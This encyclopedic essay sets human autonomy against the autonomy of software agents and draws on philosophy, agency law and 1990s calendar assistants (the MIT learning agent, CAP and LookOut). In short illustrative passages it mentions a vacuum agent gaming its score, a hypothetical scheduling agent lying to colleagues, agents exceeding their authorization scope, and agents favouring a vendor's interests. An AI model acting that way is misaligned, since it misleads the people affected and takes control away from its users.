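# Autonomy of AI agents that act for a user, and how it differs from human autonomy

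## What autonomy means for a person and for a software agent

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions, such as sending email or running code, to complete a task for someone. Its makers call it autonomous when it does this without instructions for each step. Philosophers use the same word for a person's capacity to govern their own life by aims and reasons they accept as their own. The two meanings share an origin, and people who write about AI often switch between them, which makes it hard to say what a user gives up by handing a task to an agent.

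By the mid-1990s, researchers had prototypes of software assistants that filtered and fetched information for their users. Today's agents run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares a plain language model, which produces content on request, to a copilot, and an agent, which takes the actions itself, to an autopilot. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, came out in January 2025. It typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person would, and it could order groceries or book a flight.

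### One request and the decisions inside it

Suppose a user types "find a time for this meeting" to an agent that can change the user's calendar and send email in the user's name. The user has already decided that the meeting is worth holding, who should come and roughly how soon. Smaller decisions remain, such as which calendars to check, whom to ask first, whether a dentist's appointment can be moved, and whether to send invitations before the user has seen the chosen time. The agent makes most of these, and the user may never learn that they came up.

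In *Normgiving Technology?* (2024), the philosopher Gransche distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Normative autonomy is the freedom to set, accept or reject a purpose, strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose a way of achieving it, and operational autonomy is the freedom to choose and use the means. When someone arranges a meeting, for example, whether to hold it is a normative decision, asking the busiest colleague first is a strategic one, and how to word the email is an operational one. In Gransche's view, people can delegate strategic and operational decisions to machines, but not the choice of purposes.

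The scheme is useful, though the dentist's appointment is hard to classify under it. Moving the appointment looks like only a means of freeing a slot, but it also puts a colleague's convenience ahead of the user's dental care, which is a judgement about what matters. Much of the trouble with real agents starts this way, when an agent chooses a means and implicitly decides which ends matter more.

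### Human autonomy as self-government

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). The word first described states that made their own laws, free of foreign domination and of tyranny at home. According to Gransche, Immanuel Kant established its use for persons. Kant held that a rational will obeys the moral law as a law of its own making. The content of that law cannot come from anyone's desires or circumstances, which vary from person to person, so the law must hold for every rational being. Kant's categorical imperative therefore requires people to act only on maxims (personal rules of action) that they can consistently will as universal law.

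Later philosophers extended the idea from morality to the whole of a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) calls this wider trait personal autonomy and distinguishes it from freedom. Freedom concerns whether a person can act on their desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are their own. A prisoner who wants to leave for her own reasons lacks freedom, while a cult member who goes wherever he likes but wants only what the cult has trained him to want lacks autonomy.

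Most modern accounts of autonomy set two kinds of conditions. Competency conditions require the abilities needed for self-government, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the values behind a choice be the chooser's own, and accounts disagree about what makes them so. In Harry Frankfurt's influential account, people have desires about their desires, and a person acts autonomously when the desire that moves them is one they wholeheartedly want to act on. A smoker who lights up while wishing the craving did not move him is not acting autonomously. Critics object that manipulation can shape the higher desire as easily as the lower one, and that checking the higher desire would require a still higher one, which starts an infinite regress. Defenders have tried to stop the regress by adding conditions on how the person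 came to have the desire.

*Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) describes the harder case of a 1950s housewife whose upbringing has led her to endorse her own subordination. She can pass Frankfurt's test, so some philosophers also require autonomous people to act on sound values, such as the equal dignity of all rational agents. Critics doubt that anyone can justify a list of such values. Autonomy also requires enough options. Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can only eat, sleep or scratch his ear. His wishes may be entirely his own, but he has too few options to govern his life.

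People can be autonomous even though most of their aims come from traditions, employers and families. For Gransche, people are autonomous because they can accept some of these norms as binding and reject others, or even accept a rule in general and make an exception in a particular case. A user who calls a meeting because the boss expects one can be fully autonomous, as long as they could have weighed the expectation and said no.

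### What computer scientists mean by the word

Computer scientists use the word in a more modest sense. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) listed autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, along with social ability (exchanging messages with other agents or people), reactivity (responding in good time to changes) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative toward a goal). They define an autonomous agent as one that works "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and stored state.

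That definition combines two senses of autonomy. The first is that the user doesn't have to intervene between steps, and the second is that the program has control over its behaviour, because its stored state helps determine what it does next. A system can have either without the other. A dishwasher runs for two hours without intervention but has almost no control of this sort, while a planning program may revise its plan at every change and still wait for a click before each step. In a later text, Jennings and Wooldridge admitted that autonomy is hard to define, and they described an agent as acting autonomously "in order to meet its design objectives", which are set when the agent is designed.

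The 1995 survey opens with an imagined future in which a personal assistant detects that a conference has accepted its user's paper. The assistant searches travel databases without being asked and presents the cheapest and most convenient options, then leaves the choice to the user. Thirty years later, Operator could also make the booking.

A third sense of the word concerns learning. In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts, the inputs from its sensors. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it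 back and checks again, even after dozens of such moves. Evolution built the plan in, and the wasp cannot learn that it is failing. Russell and Norvig do not recommend leaving out built-in knowledge entirely, because an agent without any would have to start by acting at random.

Their definition of a rational agent shows what such learning can change. Given the percepts so far, $p$, and built-in knowledge, $k$, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected score on a performance measure $M$:

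$a^* = \arg\max_a E[M \mid a, p, k]$

Experience adds to $p$, which improves the agent's predictions of each action's effects, but it does not change $M$. The designer usually chooses $M$. Russell and Norvig advise against scoring an agent by its own opinion of its performance, because it could then get a perfect score by deluding itself.

A scheduling agent can therefore be autonomous in all three of these senses and have no ends of its own. It works through the night, keeps track of who has replied, and changes its plan when a colleague drops out. It has inferred from two months of rejected proposals that the user wants no meetings before ten. This is a learned preference, a rule about what the user wants that comes from behaviour or feedback rather than instruction. Yet the meeting takes place for the user's reasons, and the ten o'clock rule matters only because the user seems to want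 it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise write that the people who operate AI systems mostly set the goals for now, while the systems have latitude over sub-goals and plans. They add that nothing in the idea of agency requires this arrangement, since humans and other natural agents revise their final goals too.

An agent can fail to serve the user's ends well without acquiring ends of its own. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe what computer scientists call the value alignment problem, which is that in complex settings the objective a person specifies often differs from what they truly prefer. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, which earns points for the amount of dirt it collects, can raise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. Similarly, an agent told to find the earliest slot when everyone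 is free may propose seven in the morning on a public holiday.

Users also share their influence over what an agent does with its trainers, hosts and application developers, as the position paper *AI Agents are not ready* points out. If a travel agent program favours its vendor's partner hotels, it serves an end that is neither the user's nor its own. Agents built on current language models also decline some requests. This looks like the power to reject an order, which Gransche reserves for people, but the norm behind the refusal comes from the developer's training.

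In *Autonomy*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Wheeler asks what a machine would need to be fully autonomous. Wheeler starts from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who grades autonomy by how far a system's own history has shaped its behaviour, how far the mechanisms behind that behaviour arose within the system, and how far the system can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Machines can meet all three criteria to some degree. Wheeler finds the criteria insufficient for full autonomy, because a fully autonomous agent must also form its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. A software agent that finds meeting times has no such plan.

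### The dispute over the word

Some writers would not call machines autonomous at all. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) describes autonomy as the capacity to choose one's own norms and purposes, which typically involves self-awareness and shaping one's life according to reasons and values. It holds that only human beings have this capacity in the ethically relevant sense, so applying the word to an artefact is "somewhat of a misnomer". The label matters to the Group because calling a machine autonomous might suggest that it has human dignity, which rests partly on autonomy, or that people can shift moral responsibility onto it. The Group rejects both ideas and wants humans to keep meaningful control and therefore remain answerable.

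The best reply to the Group begins with the history of the word "autonomy", which Kant took from states and applied to persons. As Gransche notes, anyone who appeals to Kant to correct the phrase "autonomous robots" can be corrected in turn by appeal to Herodotus, who used the word in a political sense. The Group also denies autonomy to every artefact, however advanced, without arguing that a machine could never have self-awareness. Its practical worry survives both points. Gransche quotes a 2002 paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that distinguishes autonomous systems from automatic ones by crediting the autonomous ones with free will, although a drone's choice of route can be explained without it. The Group's conclusion about responsibility does not depend on how the word is used, because a user or a company can be answerable for an agent whether or not it is called autonomous.

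Formosa uses "autonomy" for both people and machines, but distinguishes kinds and degrees of it. Formosa borrows a definition of machine autonomy as a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its environment, independently of real-time human input. A machine has more autonomy when it can respond to a wider range of inputs and act in a wider range of conditions. Formosa sees a real overlap with human autonomy, since both involve self-government across significant choices, and both increase when one takes on such choices and decrease when one hands them over. The differences are moral, in that manipulation and surveillance are wrongs only against human autonomy, and respect for autonomy requires the consent of people but not, at least for now, of machines.

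Gransche's levels provide an objection to Formosa's view. An agent that coordinates a thousand calendars has no more say over why people should meet than an agent that handles one, yet it would have far more autonomy if autonomy were a matter of range. A wider range of means gives an agent no freedom over purposes, so a common scale for people and machines hides the difference that matters most to a user. The objection seems right, but it does little to weaken Formosa's argument, which is mainly about how machines affect people's autonomy.

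Hooker and Kim (2019) argue in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a machine that ignores ethics is merely independent, contrary to the common worry that autonomous machines will ignore ethics. They define an action, as opposed to a hiccup or a mosquito bite, as behaviour that the agent's reasons can explain, which requires those reasons to be coherent. A reason that justifies an act for one agent must justify it for any agent in the same position, so an agent's reasons are coherent only if they would still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Hooker and Kim call this the generalization principle. They treat ethical principles in general as conditions of coherence, and conclude that an unethical act is not autonomous.

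Applied to the meeting, the principle would stop an agent from falsely telling colleagues that the user is free only on Tuesday to make them reply quickly. If every scheduling agent did this, nobody would believe the claim and replies would slow down again. The principle does not forbid all lies. Hooker and Kim defend the office workers who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was. That lie would have kept the secret even if everyone with the same reason told it and the police believed none of them.

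Hooker and Kim's argument is weakest where it moves from explaining an action to justifying it. A swindler's greed adequately explains the swindle, even though the swindler could not will that everyone cheat. If Hooker and Kim are right, the swindler did not act autonomously, and it is hard to say why we hold him responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, as a rough test, that a conception of basic autonomy should count most adults as autonomous and fit our judgements about responsibility. Hooker and Kim's conception does badly on this test, but it works better as a standard for designers. They suggest applying the principles to the designer until machines can formulate coherent reasons of their own, which they call an extremely daunting challenge.

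Using separate names for human autonomy and agent autonomy reduces confusion. Human autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own life by aims and reasons they accept as their own. Nobody in this dispute claims that current scheduling agents have this capacity. Agent autonomy is the extent to which an agent works without the user's involvement. It comes in degrees, which several researchers have tried to grade, but a high degree of it does not determine whose ends the work serves.

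### Delegation

In delegation, a principal hands a task to an agent within stated or understood limits. The principal is the person on whose behalf the agent acts, usually the user. Lawyers worked out this relationship for human agents, such as brokers and employees, long before software agents existed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law, says that agency arises when a principal assents to another person acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and that person consents. A neighbour who mows your lawn as a surprise acts on your behalf but is not your agent in this sense, because you had no control over the mowing.

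Several of the Restatement's rules apply to the meeting with little change. An agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has expressed, that the principal wants it to do so. The agent must stay within that authority and obey lawful instructions. For software, the corresponding idea is authorization scope, the set of actions the principal has allowed for a task, as distinct from what the agent can technically do. An agent that can write to a calendar can delete every entry in it, but a request to find one free hour does not authorize that, even though the user never ruled it out. Authority can also lapse. If the meeting was about a client's visit and the client cancels, the agent should conclude that the user no longer wants the meeting. With narrow exceptions, the principal can revoke authority despite any earlier agreement with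 the agent, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it.

The legal concept of agency does not fit software perfectly. A human agent consents to the role, can renounce it, and has a life outside it. American law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the program is not a legal agent. Desai and Riedl write that agents in computing are tools that augment our capacity, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. They therefore use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. *AI Agents are not ready* is more pessimistic, and argues that current agents cannot fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the threat of liability does not deter them. If so, the user's control matters more, because neither conscience nor fear of a lawsuit would restrain the agent.

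### How an agent can enlarge or shrink its user's autonomy

Formosa argues that the decisions a machine makes do not necessarily reduce the user's autonomy. A machine can help people reach more valuable ends, strengthen the abilities they need to govern themselves, and make choices that better reflect what they care about. If an agent schedules a meeting, for example, the user can spend the hour they would have spent trading emails on the project the meeting is for. A summary showing that the user has declined every Friday meeting since March might also teach them something about their own priorities.

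Formosa lists five ways the same independence can work against the user. People may achieve fewer valuable ends themselves, lose abilities through disuse, choose less authentically, become more vulnerable, or have their autonomy disrespected. Formosa is writing about social robots and warns that other technology may not have all of these effects, but none of them requires a robot body. If an agent still fills a user's week by a rule set last spring, the user may keep living in a way they would no longer choose. They may not notice if they have stopped looking at the calendar, and if the service gets a new owner, they depend on that owner's decisions.

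An agent's effect on its user's autonomy depends partly on who can intervene. In Formosa's terms, a human is in the loop when the machine waits for the human to decide, on the loop when the human may decide but the machine otherwise goes ahead, and out of the loop when the human cannot decide. An agent scheduling a meeting might offer three slots and wait, announce that it will send the invitations at five unless the user objects, or send them without giving the user a chance to object. Asking for approval at every step does not work for every task. Chai and Railton observe that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way, but also that its autonomy reduces human control. The passenger still needs to control the destination while the taxi decides where to turn.

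Users keep control of a software agent's goal only if three conditions hold, and real agents since the 1990s have met them very unevenly. One is that the user knows the agent's limits, including which actions it is authorized to take and whether anything enforces those limits. Limits that exist only in the user's mind don't protect anyone, and researchers now measure how often agents exceed what their users have authorized.

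The user must be able to see how an agent carries out its task. Kolt asks when an agent must inform its user or seek renewed consent, and doubts that ordinary monitoring will suffice for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Execution is opaque when the user can neither follow the work as it happens nor reconstruct it afterwards. The user then cannot tell whether a good result came from sound work or luck, or know when something needs to be stopped.

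Finally, the user needs to be able to stop the agent and, separately, to undo what it has done. Revoking the agent's authority affects only what happens afterward, and under the Restatement a colleague who reasonably relies on an invitation sent in the user's name may still hold the user to it after the agent's actual authority has ended. Desai and Riedl want agents to explain themselves partly so that users can see when and how to reverse an action. The user can restore a deleted calendar entry from a backup, but cannot take back an email that a client has read, so control over the email is useful only before the agent sends it.

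## Scheduling assistants of the 1990s that learned when to act alone

In the 1990s, three research groups built calendar assistants that learned about their users by watching them work, and each group chose a different rule for when the assistant could act without the user's approval. An agent from the MIT Media Lab could reply to invitations by itself once its confidence passed a level the user had set. CAP, from Carnegie Mellon University, filled in suggestions and left the decisions to the user. Microsoft's LookOut compared the expected value of acting, asking and waiting.

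### How the MIT agent predicted its user's answers

Usually, either the user wrote rules for an assistant or engineers built in knowledge of the user. Maes and Kozierok, in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), criticized both approaches. Users would have to notice that a rule might help, express it in an abstract language and keep it up to date as their habits changed. Built-in knowledge took engineers a great deal of work and could not adapt to individual users. Maes and Kozierok proposed an agent that starts with very little knowledge and copies what its user does. They expected this to work only for tasks, such as scheduling, in which each person repeats the same actions but different people repeat different ones. If everyone repeated the same actions, engineers could build in the common pattern once.

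*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a calendar agent. Everyone in an office has a calendar program with an agent attached, and the programs exchange invitations as structured email. The user can accept an invitation, decline it, ask for another time or agree to attend part of the meeting. At first the user does all of this by hand, while the agent stores each situation with the action the user took. A situation consists of 32 features covering the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and how full the user's day and week already are.

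When a new invitation arrives, the agent computes its distance from every stored situation as a weighted sum of the differences between their features. Two values of a feature are close if they have tended to occur with the same action. A feature gets a large weight if its value in the new invitation has predicted the user's action well. For example, if the user has declined almost everything that starts at 8 a.m., an 8 a.m. start will count heavily, whoever sent the invitation. The agent recomputes these statistics once a day, preferably overnight, because the calculation is slow.

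The agent then takes the five closest situations and scores each action found among them by adding up $1/d$ for every situation with that action, where $d$ is the situation's distance. It predicts the action with the highest score. Suppose the five closest situations are three acceptances at distances 2, 4 and 4, and two refusals at distances 5 and 10. Accepting scores $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1$ and refusing scores $1/5 + 1/10 = 0.3$, so the agent predicts that the user will accept.

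It also computes a confidence in the prediction:

$c = \left(1 - \frac{d_p/n_p}{d_o/n_o}\right) \times \frac{n_p + n_o}{5}$

Here $d_p$ is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, and $n_p$ is the number of the five cases with that action that lie within a fixed maximum distance. $d_o$ and $n_o$ are the same quantities for cases with a different action, except that $n_o$ is never less than 1. The agent replaces a negative result with zero. In the example, the confidence is $1 - (2/3)/(5/2)$, or about 0.73. If the closest refusal had been at distance 2 instead of 5, the agent would still have predicted acceptance, but with a confidence of only 0.33. The last factor in the formula lowers the confidence when few of the five cases are similar to the new one, as happens when the agent is new.

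This number is not a probability, because nothing in the formula ensures that predictions with a confidence of 0.73 are right 73% of the time. Users can learn how reliable a given confidence level is only from the agent's record, so Kozierok and Maes intended to show them a graph of its past right and wrong predictions.

When the agent makes a mistake, it learns by storing the user's actual choice as a new case. It also explains its prediction and asks whether it gave too much or too little importance to something, such as the person who called the meeting. If the user accepts an invitation that the agent predicted they would decline, and says they did so because that person is important, the agent raises its rating of the person. Users can also edit these ratings directly. In the 1993 version, they can train the agent on made-up cases, leaving the irrelevant features blank.

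### From prediction to permission

The user of the MIT agent sets two confidence thresholds, which Maes and Kozierok call "tell-me" and "do-it". The agent suggests the action it predicts when its confidence is above the lower "tell-me" threshold, and takes it without asking when its confidence is above the higher "do-it" threshold. If its confidence is below both, it leaves the invitation to the user. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the agent in the example would suggest accepting at a confidence of 0.73 but would not send the acceptance.

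Each kind of action has its own pair of thresholds, so a user can demand more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. Kozierok and Maes also suggest letting the agent act alone only when the meeting is at least a certain amount of time away, so that the user can notice and correct a mistake before the meeting.

The do-it threshold matters because an agent cannot infer what it is allowed to do from a record of what someone has done. A person who has accepted thirty invitations from the head of department will probably accept the next one, but has not authorized anyone to accept it for them. In the MIT design, the user gives that authorization by choosing the threshold. This is an odd kind of authorization because a user who sets the level at 0.8 approves every future acceptance that scores above 0.8 without knowing which invitations those will be. What the user has authorized depends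 partly on how the agent calculates the scores, and it changes as the agent stores more cases.

An agent can also predict a user's choices accurately and still serve the user badly. If someone accepts too many meetings and regrets it, an agent that imitates them perfectly will accept too many as well. On Frankfurt's account, this may be a habit the user does not want to have, but the agent's memory contains only situations and actions, not whether the user was glad of those actions. The user can correct the agent by overriding it or training it on invented cases, but has to notice the habit first.

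The design lets the user inspect a good deal for its time. A small cartoon face in the corner of the screen shows whether the agent is watching, offering a suggestion, unsure or carrying out an action. The agent can explain a suggestion by pointing to similar earlier situations in which the user took the same action. On request, it lists everything it has done by itself, and the user can mark actions that it should not repeat. This list helps the user teach the agent, but the user sees it only after the colleague has received the agent's reply.

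The ratings of colleagues are more delicate, because agents share them with each other. When someone wants to find a good time for a meeting, their agent first requests the other users' free times from their agents. It then requests two sets of numbers from each agent: how well each free slot would suit its user, and how important that user considers each of the other participants, on a scale from −100 to +100, where zero is neutral. A slot's convenience is the sum of everyone's preference for it, with each person's preference weighted by the total importance that the others assign to them. Each agent thus passes on what it has inferred about its user's opinion of the director or of a junior student. Users can look up and change the ratings, but someone who has never opened that part of the program may not realize that their agent has such ratings to share.

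### How well the predictions worked

Kozierok and Maes tested the agents on simulated data, which let them cover several months of meetings in a short time. They invented a professor, her director and six students, mostly modelled on real people, and gave each person regular commitments and preferred meeting times. They then wrote a series of invitations and decided how each person would respond. Seven agents had to predict the responses.

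Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random. After that, errors became much rarer, and confidence rose for correct predictions but stayed low for wrong ones. The agents for the two people with the most idiosyncratic habits had the hardest task. Another person had fairly unusual preferences but disliked weekly meetings and so received many similar one-off requests, which helped the agent identify the relevant features. Twice during the test, the agents had to find a time in a given week for the whole group to meet, and each time they found a slot everyone could accept. The second slot was less convenient for two people, but a check by hand found no better one.

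These results support the basic idea, but they don't settle whether a user should turn on automatic replies. The simulated people answered according to characteristics the researchers had assigned them. Maes and Kozierok expected real people to be less consistent and the agents to take longer to learn, and they had begun trials in their own office. A user choosing a do-it threshold would benefit most from knowing the share of predictions above it that were wrong. The two papers instead give plots, the general trend, and thresholds that a user might reasonably pick after seeing the plot.

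### CAP and the choice to offer defaults

Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon worked on the same problem with CAP (Calendar Apprentice). As the user entered a meeting, CAP suggested details such as its location, duration and day of the week. The user could keep each suggestion or type something else, and CAP used the completed entry as a new training example.

CAP learned with decision trees, which sort past meetings by a sequence of questions, such as whether the other person is a student and whether the meeting is one-to-one. The learning program picks the question that best separates the meetings by the detail it has to predict, say duration, then repeats this within each group until most meetings in a group have the same duration. Each path through the tree gives a rule. An invented example is that one-to-one meetings with students last thirty minutes. For a new meeting, the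 program follows the questions to a group and proposes that group's usual duration. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also tried a neural network, which adjusts numerical connections and does not produce rules a person can read.

The two groups disagreed about whether to store rules or past cases. Kozierok and Maes point out that a rule omits the details of the meetings behind it, whereas their agent stores each case and can use those details when a similar one comes up. A rule about staff meetings might not reflect an annual budget meeting that always runs for three hours, but the MIT agent would keep that meeting in memory until it needed the space. Using stored cases requires more computation for each prediction, but Kozierok and Maes did not consider this a problem, since nobody needs an answer to an invitation within a second. Rules make it easier for a user to predict what the program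 will do. A user who reads "one-to-one meetings with students last thirty minutes" knows what it will propose next week, while a list of similar past cases explains one suggestion but is little help in predicting the next.

According to Kozierok and Maes, the Carnegie Mellon group's results with CAP were very promising and often better than those of hand-coded systems. That supports using CAP's guesses as defaults, but a program can beat hand-written rules and still be wrong too often to act alone. If CAP proposed the wrong room, the user could see the mistake at once and type the right one. If it had booked the room and told five people, someone would have had to write to them all. Because the user checked every default, CAP's guesses could also be useful long before they were reliable.

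Kozierok and Maes's agent could estimate its own accuracy. They saw this as an advantage over CAP, because such an estimate can determine whether a prediction is good enough to suggest or even to automate. The advantage is real, but an agent doesn't need to store cases to have it. A decision tree can also give a rough estimate, based on the share of past meetings in a group that fit the rule. Electric Elves, a later office system that cancelled its users' meetings, applied CAP's method to decisions that it then carried out.

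### LookOut and the expected value of acting

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used decision theory to derive how much confidence an action should require, which users can't learn from a default or hand-set threshold. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked with Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

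The probability came from a text classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then continued to learn from its user. It stored a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading it. Users could schedule when LookOut would retrain on the stored examples.

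LookOut also had to interpret words such as "tomorrow", which it counted from the date of the message, not the day the user read it. If it could not identify a particular time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain, so that there is less to undo.

Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the appointment, given the email. Four outcomes are possible, because the user either wants it or doesn't and the program either acts or waits. Each outcome has a utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good it is for the user. Write $A_1$ for the utility of acting when the user wants the appointment and $A_0$ for the utility of acting when they don't, and $W_1$ and $W_0$ for the same two utilities of waiting. The expected utilities are

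$EU(\text{act}) = pA_1 + (1-p)A_0$

$EU(\text{wait}) = pW_1 + (1-p)W_0$

The program should act when the first is larger than the second. Setting them equal and solving for $p$ gives the action threshold, the level of confidence above which an agent acts without asking:

$p^* = \frac{W_0 - A_0}{(W_0 - A_0) + (A_1 - W_1)}$

The term $W_0 - A_0$ is the harm done by an unwanted action, and $A_1 - W_1$ is the gain from a wanted one. If the harm and the gain are equal, the program should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want the appointment. If the harm is four times the gain, the program should act only when that probability is at least 0.8. Horvitz notes that choosing a threshold directly implies a set of utilities. For example, someone who picks 0.8 by feel is treating a wrong action as four times as bad as a right one is good.

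The threshold can change from one moment to the next. According to Horvitz, it should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window then does more harm. It should fall when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. A larger screen can also lower it, since an unneeded window is less likely to cover what the user is reading.

### Asking as a third choice

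The program can also ask the user whether to act. A question takes some of the user's time even when the answer is yes, so asking is usually worse than a correct action but usually better than an incorrect one. The following invented values show how asking changes the thresholds.

| Choice | User wants the entry | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 1 |

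The expected utility of acting is $0.4 + 0.6p$, that of asking is $0.8 + 0.1p$, and that of waiting is $1 - 0.4p$. Asking overtakes waiting at $p = 0.4$, and acting overtakes asking at $p = 0.8$, so the agent should wait below 0.4, ask between 0.4 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. If it could not ask, it would act above 0.6, so being able to ask keeps it from acting alone between 0.6 and 0.8.

Now suppose that a wrong action is worth 0 instead of 0.4, perhaps because the entry also sends an invitation to a client. Acting is then worth $p$, which exceeds the value of asking only when $p$ is above about 0.89. The threshold between waiting and asking stays at 0.4, because it does not depend on the value of acting. The agent therefore asks when $p$ is between 0.4 and about 0.89, a wider range than before.

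If interruptions annoy the user so much that both values of asking fall by 0.2, asking is worth at most 0.7. If the values of acting and waiting stay the same, the better of the two is always worth at least 0.76, so the agent stops asking and acts alone once the probability that the user wants the action reaches 0.6. A user who tells the agent to interrupt less therefore gets more actions without approval, unless the agent also treats those actions as more harmful. This is consistent with the user's stated utilities, but the user may have meant something quite different by that instruction.

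LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace these with their own, and the program would recompute its thresholds for asking and acting, or they could set the thresholds directly. They could also restrict LookOut to manual operation, where it took no action until they clicked its icon. In that mode, it could put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and show a summary of the intended action when the user moved the cursor over it. This let users judge the program's timing before letting it act on its own. The summary did not show which words in the email had produced the probability.

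LookOut needed a separate model of timing, since a correct offer of help can still come too early. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time increased with the length of the message, then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers, and it could fit a separate pattern to each user. If a user did not answer its question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

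The threshold is right only if the probability and the utilities are right. Horvitz reports no accuracy figures for the classifier, and most users probably never changed the default utilities, so Microsoft's researchers had in effect decided for them how bad an interruption was. Mistakes did little harm in LookOut because its strongest action was to prepare an appointment that the user still had to save. The same equations would apply to an agent that sends email to clients, but $A_0$ would have to reflect the harm to people outside the conversation, which is much harder to quantify.

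### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Some researchers thought that software should not guess at its users' wishes. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in the early 1980s for programs in which people act on visible objects, see the effect immediately and can easily reverse it. Dragging a file into a folder is an example. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), he argues that such programs leave users feeling that they have mastered the tool and done the work themselves.

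Shneiderman objects to adaptive agents largely because of how their surprises affect users. When a program does something unexpected, users have to stop and find out what it did. They may then become anxious because they can't predict the next change or don't know how to get back to the previous state. It helps if the program asks before acting, but the question also breaks the user's concentration. Even occasional surprises can discourage people from using an agent, and Shneiderman cites pilots who switch off automatic systems that they can't predict. He proposes a better control panel instead, where users specify what they want the computer to do, including processes that run on a schedule.

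His other concern was responsibility. He thought advocates of agents usually avoided the question of who is responsible when an agent fails, and that their designs rarely let users monitor the agent or see what it had inferred about them. The MIT calendar agent was a partial exception because it had explanations, editable ratings and a report of its actions. These tools showed users what the agent had done and why, but were less useful for predicting what it would do next, which depended on 32 features whose weights could change overnight.

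From the start, Pattie Maes and Kozierok called Shneiderman's argument about control convincing for an agent that is sophisticated and autonomous from the first day. They answered that a learning agent begins with almost no ability, so its user has time to understand how it makes decisions before handing anything over. This works as long as the user's life stays roughly the same. Kozierok and Maes noted that university schedules change often, and they planned to let users tell the agent that some of their recent behaviour would be a poor guide to the future.

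*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) is an edited record of debates between Shneiderman and Maes at two conferences that year. Shneiderman showed a display of about 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. Some unexpected lines turned out to be groups of people from the same county, brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might spot in such a display.

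Maes replied that she and Shneiderman were working on different problems. His users were professionals with well-organized data, while hers were untrained people using the World Wide Web, which was disorganized and constantly changing. She argued that people with too much to do have to delegate, and that they would not want to do some tasks even with a perfect interface. For example, she would not repair her own car, however well designed its controls were. She didn't mind giving up control over the details to a mechanic, as long as the mechanic did a reasonable job. She also rejected the choice between the two approaches, because a user with an agent still needs a good interface for doing things without it.

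The car example is a stronger argument for delegation than for learned preferences. The owner tells the mechanic what to fix, whereas an agent that infers the task from past behaviour may start a job that nobody requested. Another of Maes's examples is closer to the mechanic. In Kasbah, a marketplace her group had built, a user might tell an agent to sell a music CD within two months, asking $12 at first and going no lower than $9. The agent chooses when to drop the price, but the user has set explicit limits and can check afterwards whether the agent kept to them. The user cannot check a do-it threshold of 0.8 in the same way, because they cannot tell in advance which actions it covers.

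Maes expected agents to keep making mistakes. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, quoted in Elon University's *We never will get 100 percent accuracy*, she said that anyone who delegates to a person or a program gives up some accuracy. In the debate she said she had therefore concentrated on tasks where errors do little harm, such as recommending web pages. Answering invitations is riskier, since a bad recommendation wastes a few seconds but a wrong refusal may offend a colleague or make the user miss an important meeting.

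By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes had moved closer together. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point: programs might adapt "below the table" as long as the part users deal with stays predictable, much as a car's engine adjusts to the temperature while the ignition key works the same way every morning. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and take control when they want it. They still differed over the word "agent", which Shneiderman thought encouraged designers to neglect the interface and the public to blame the computer.

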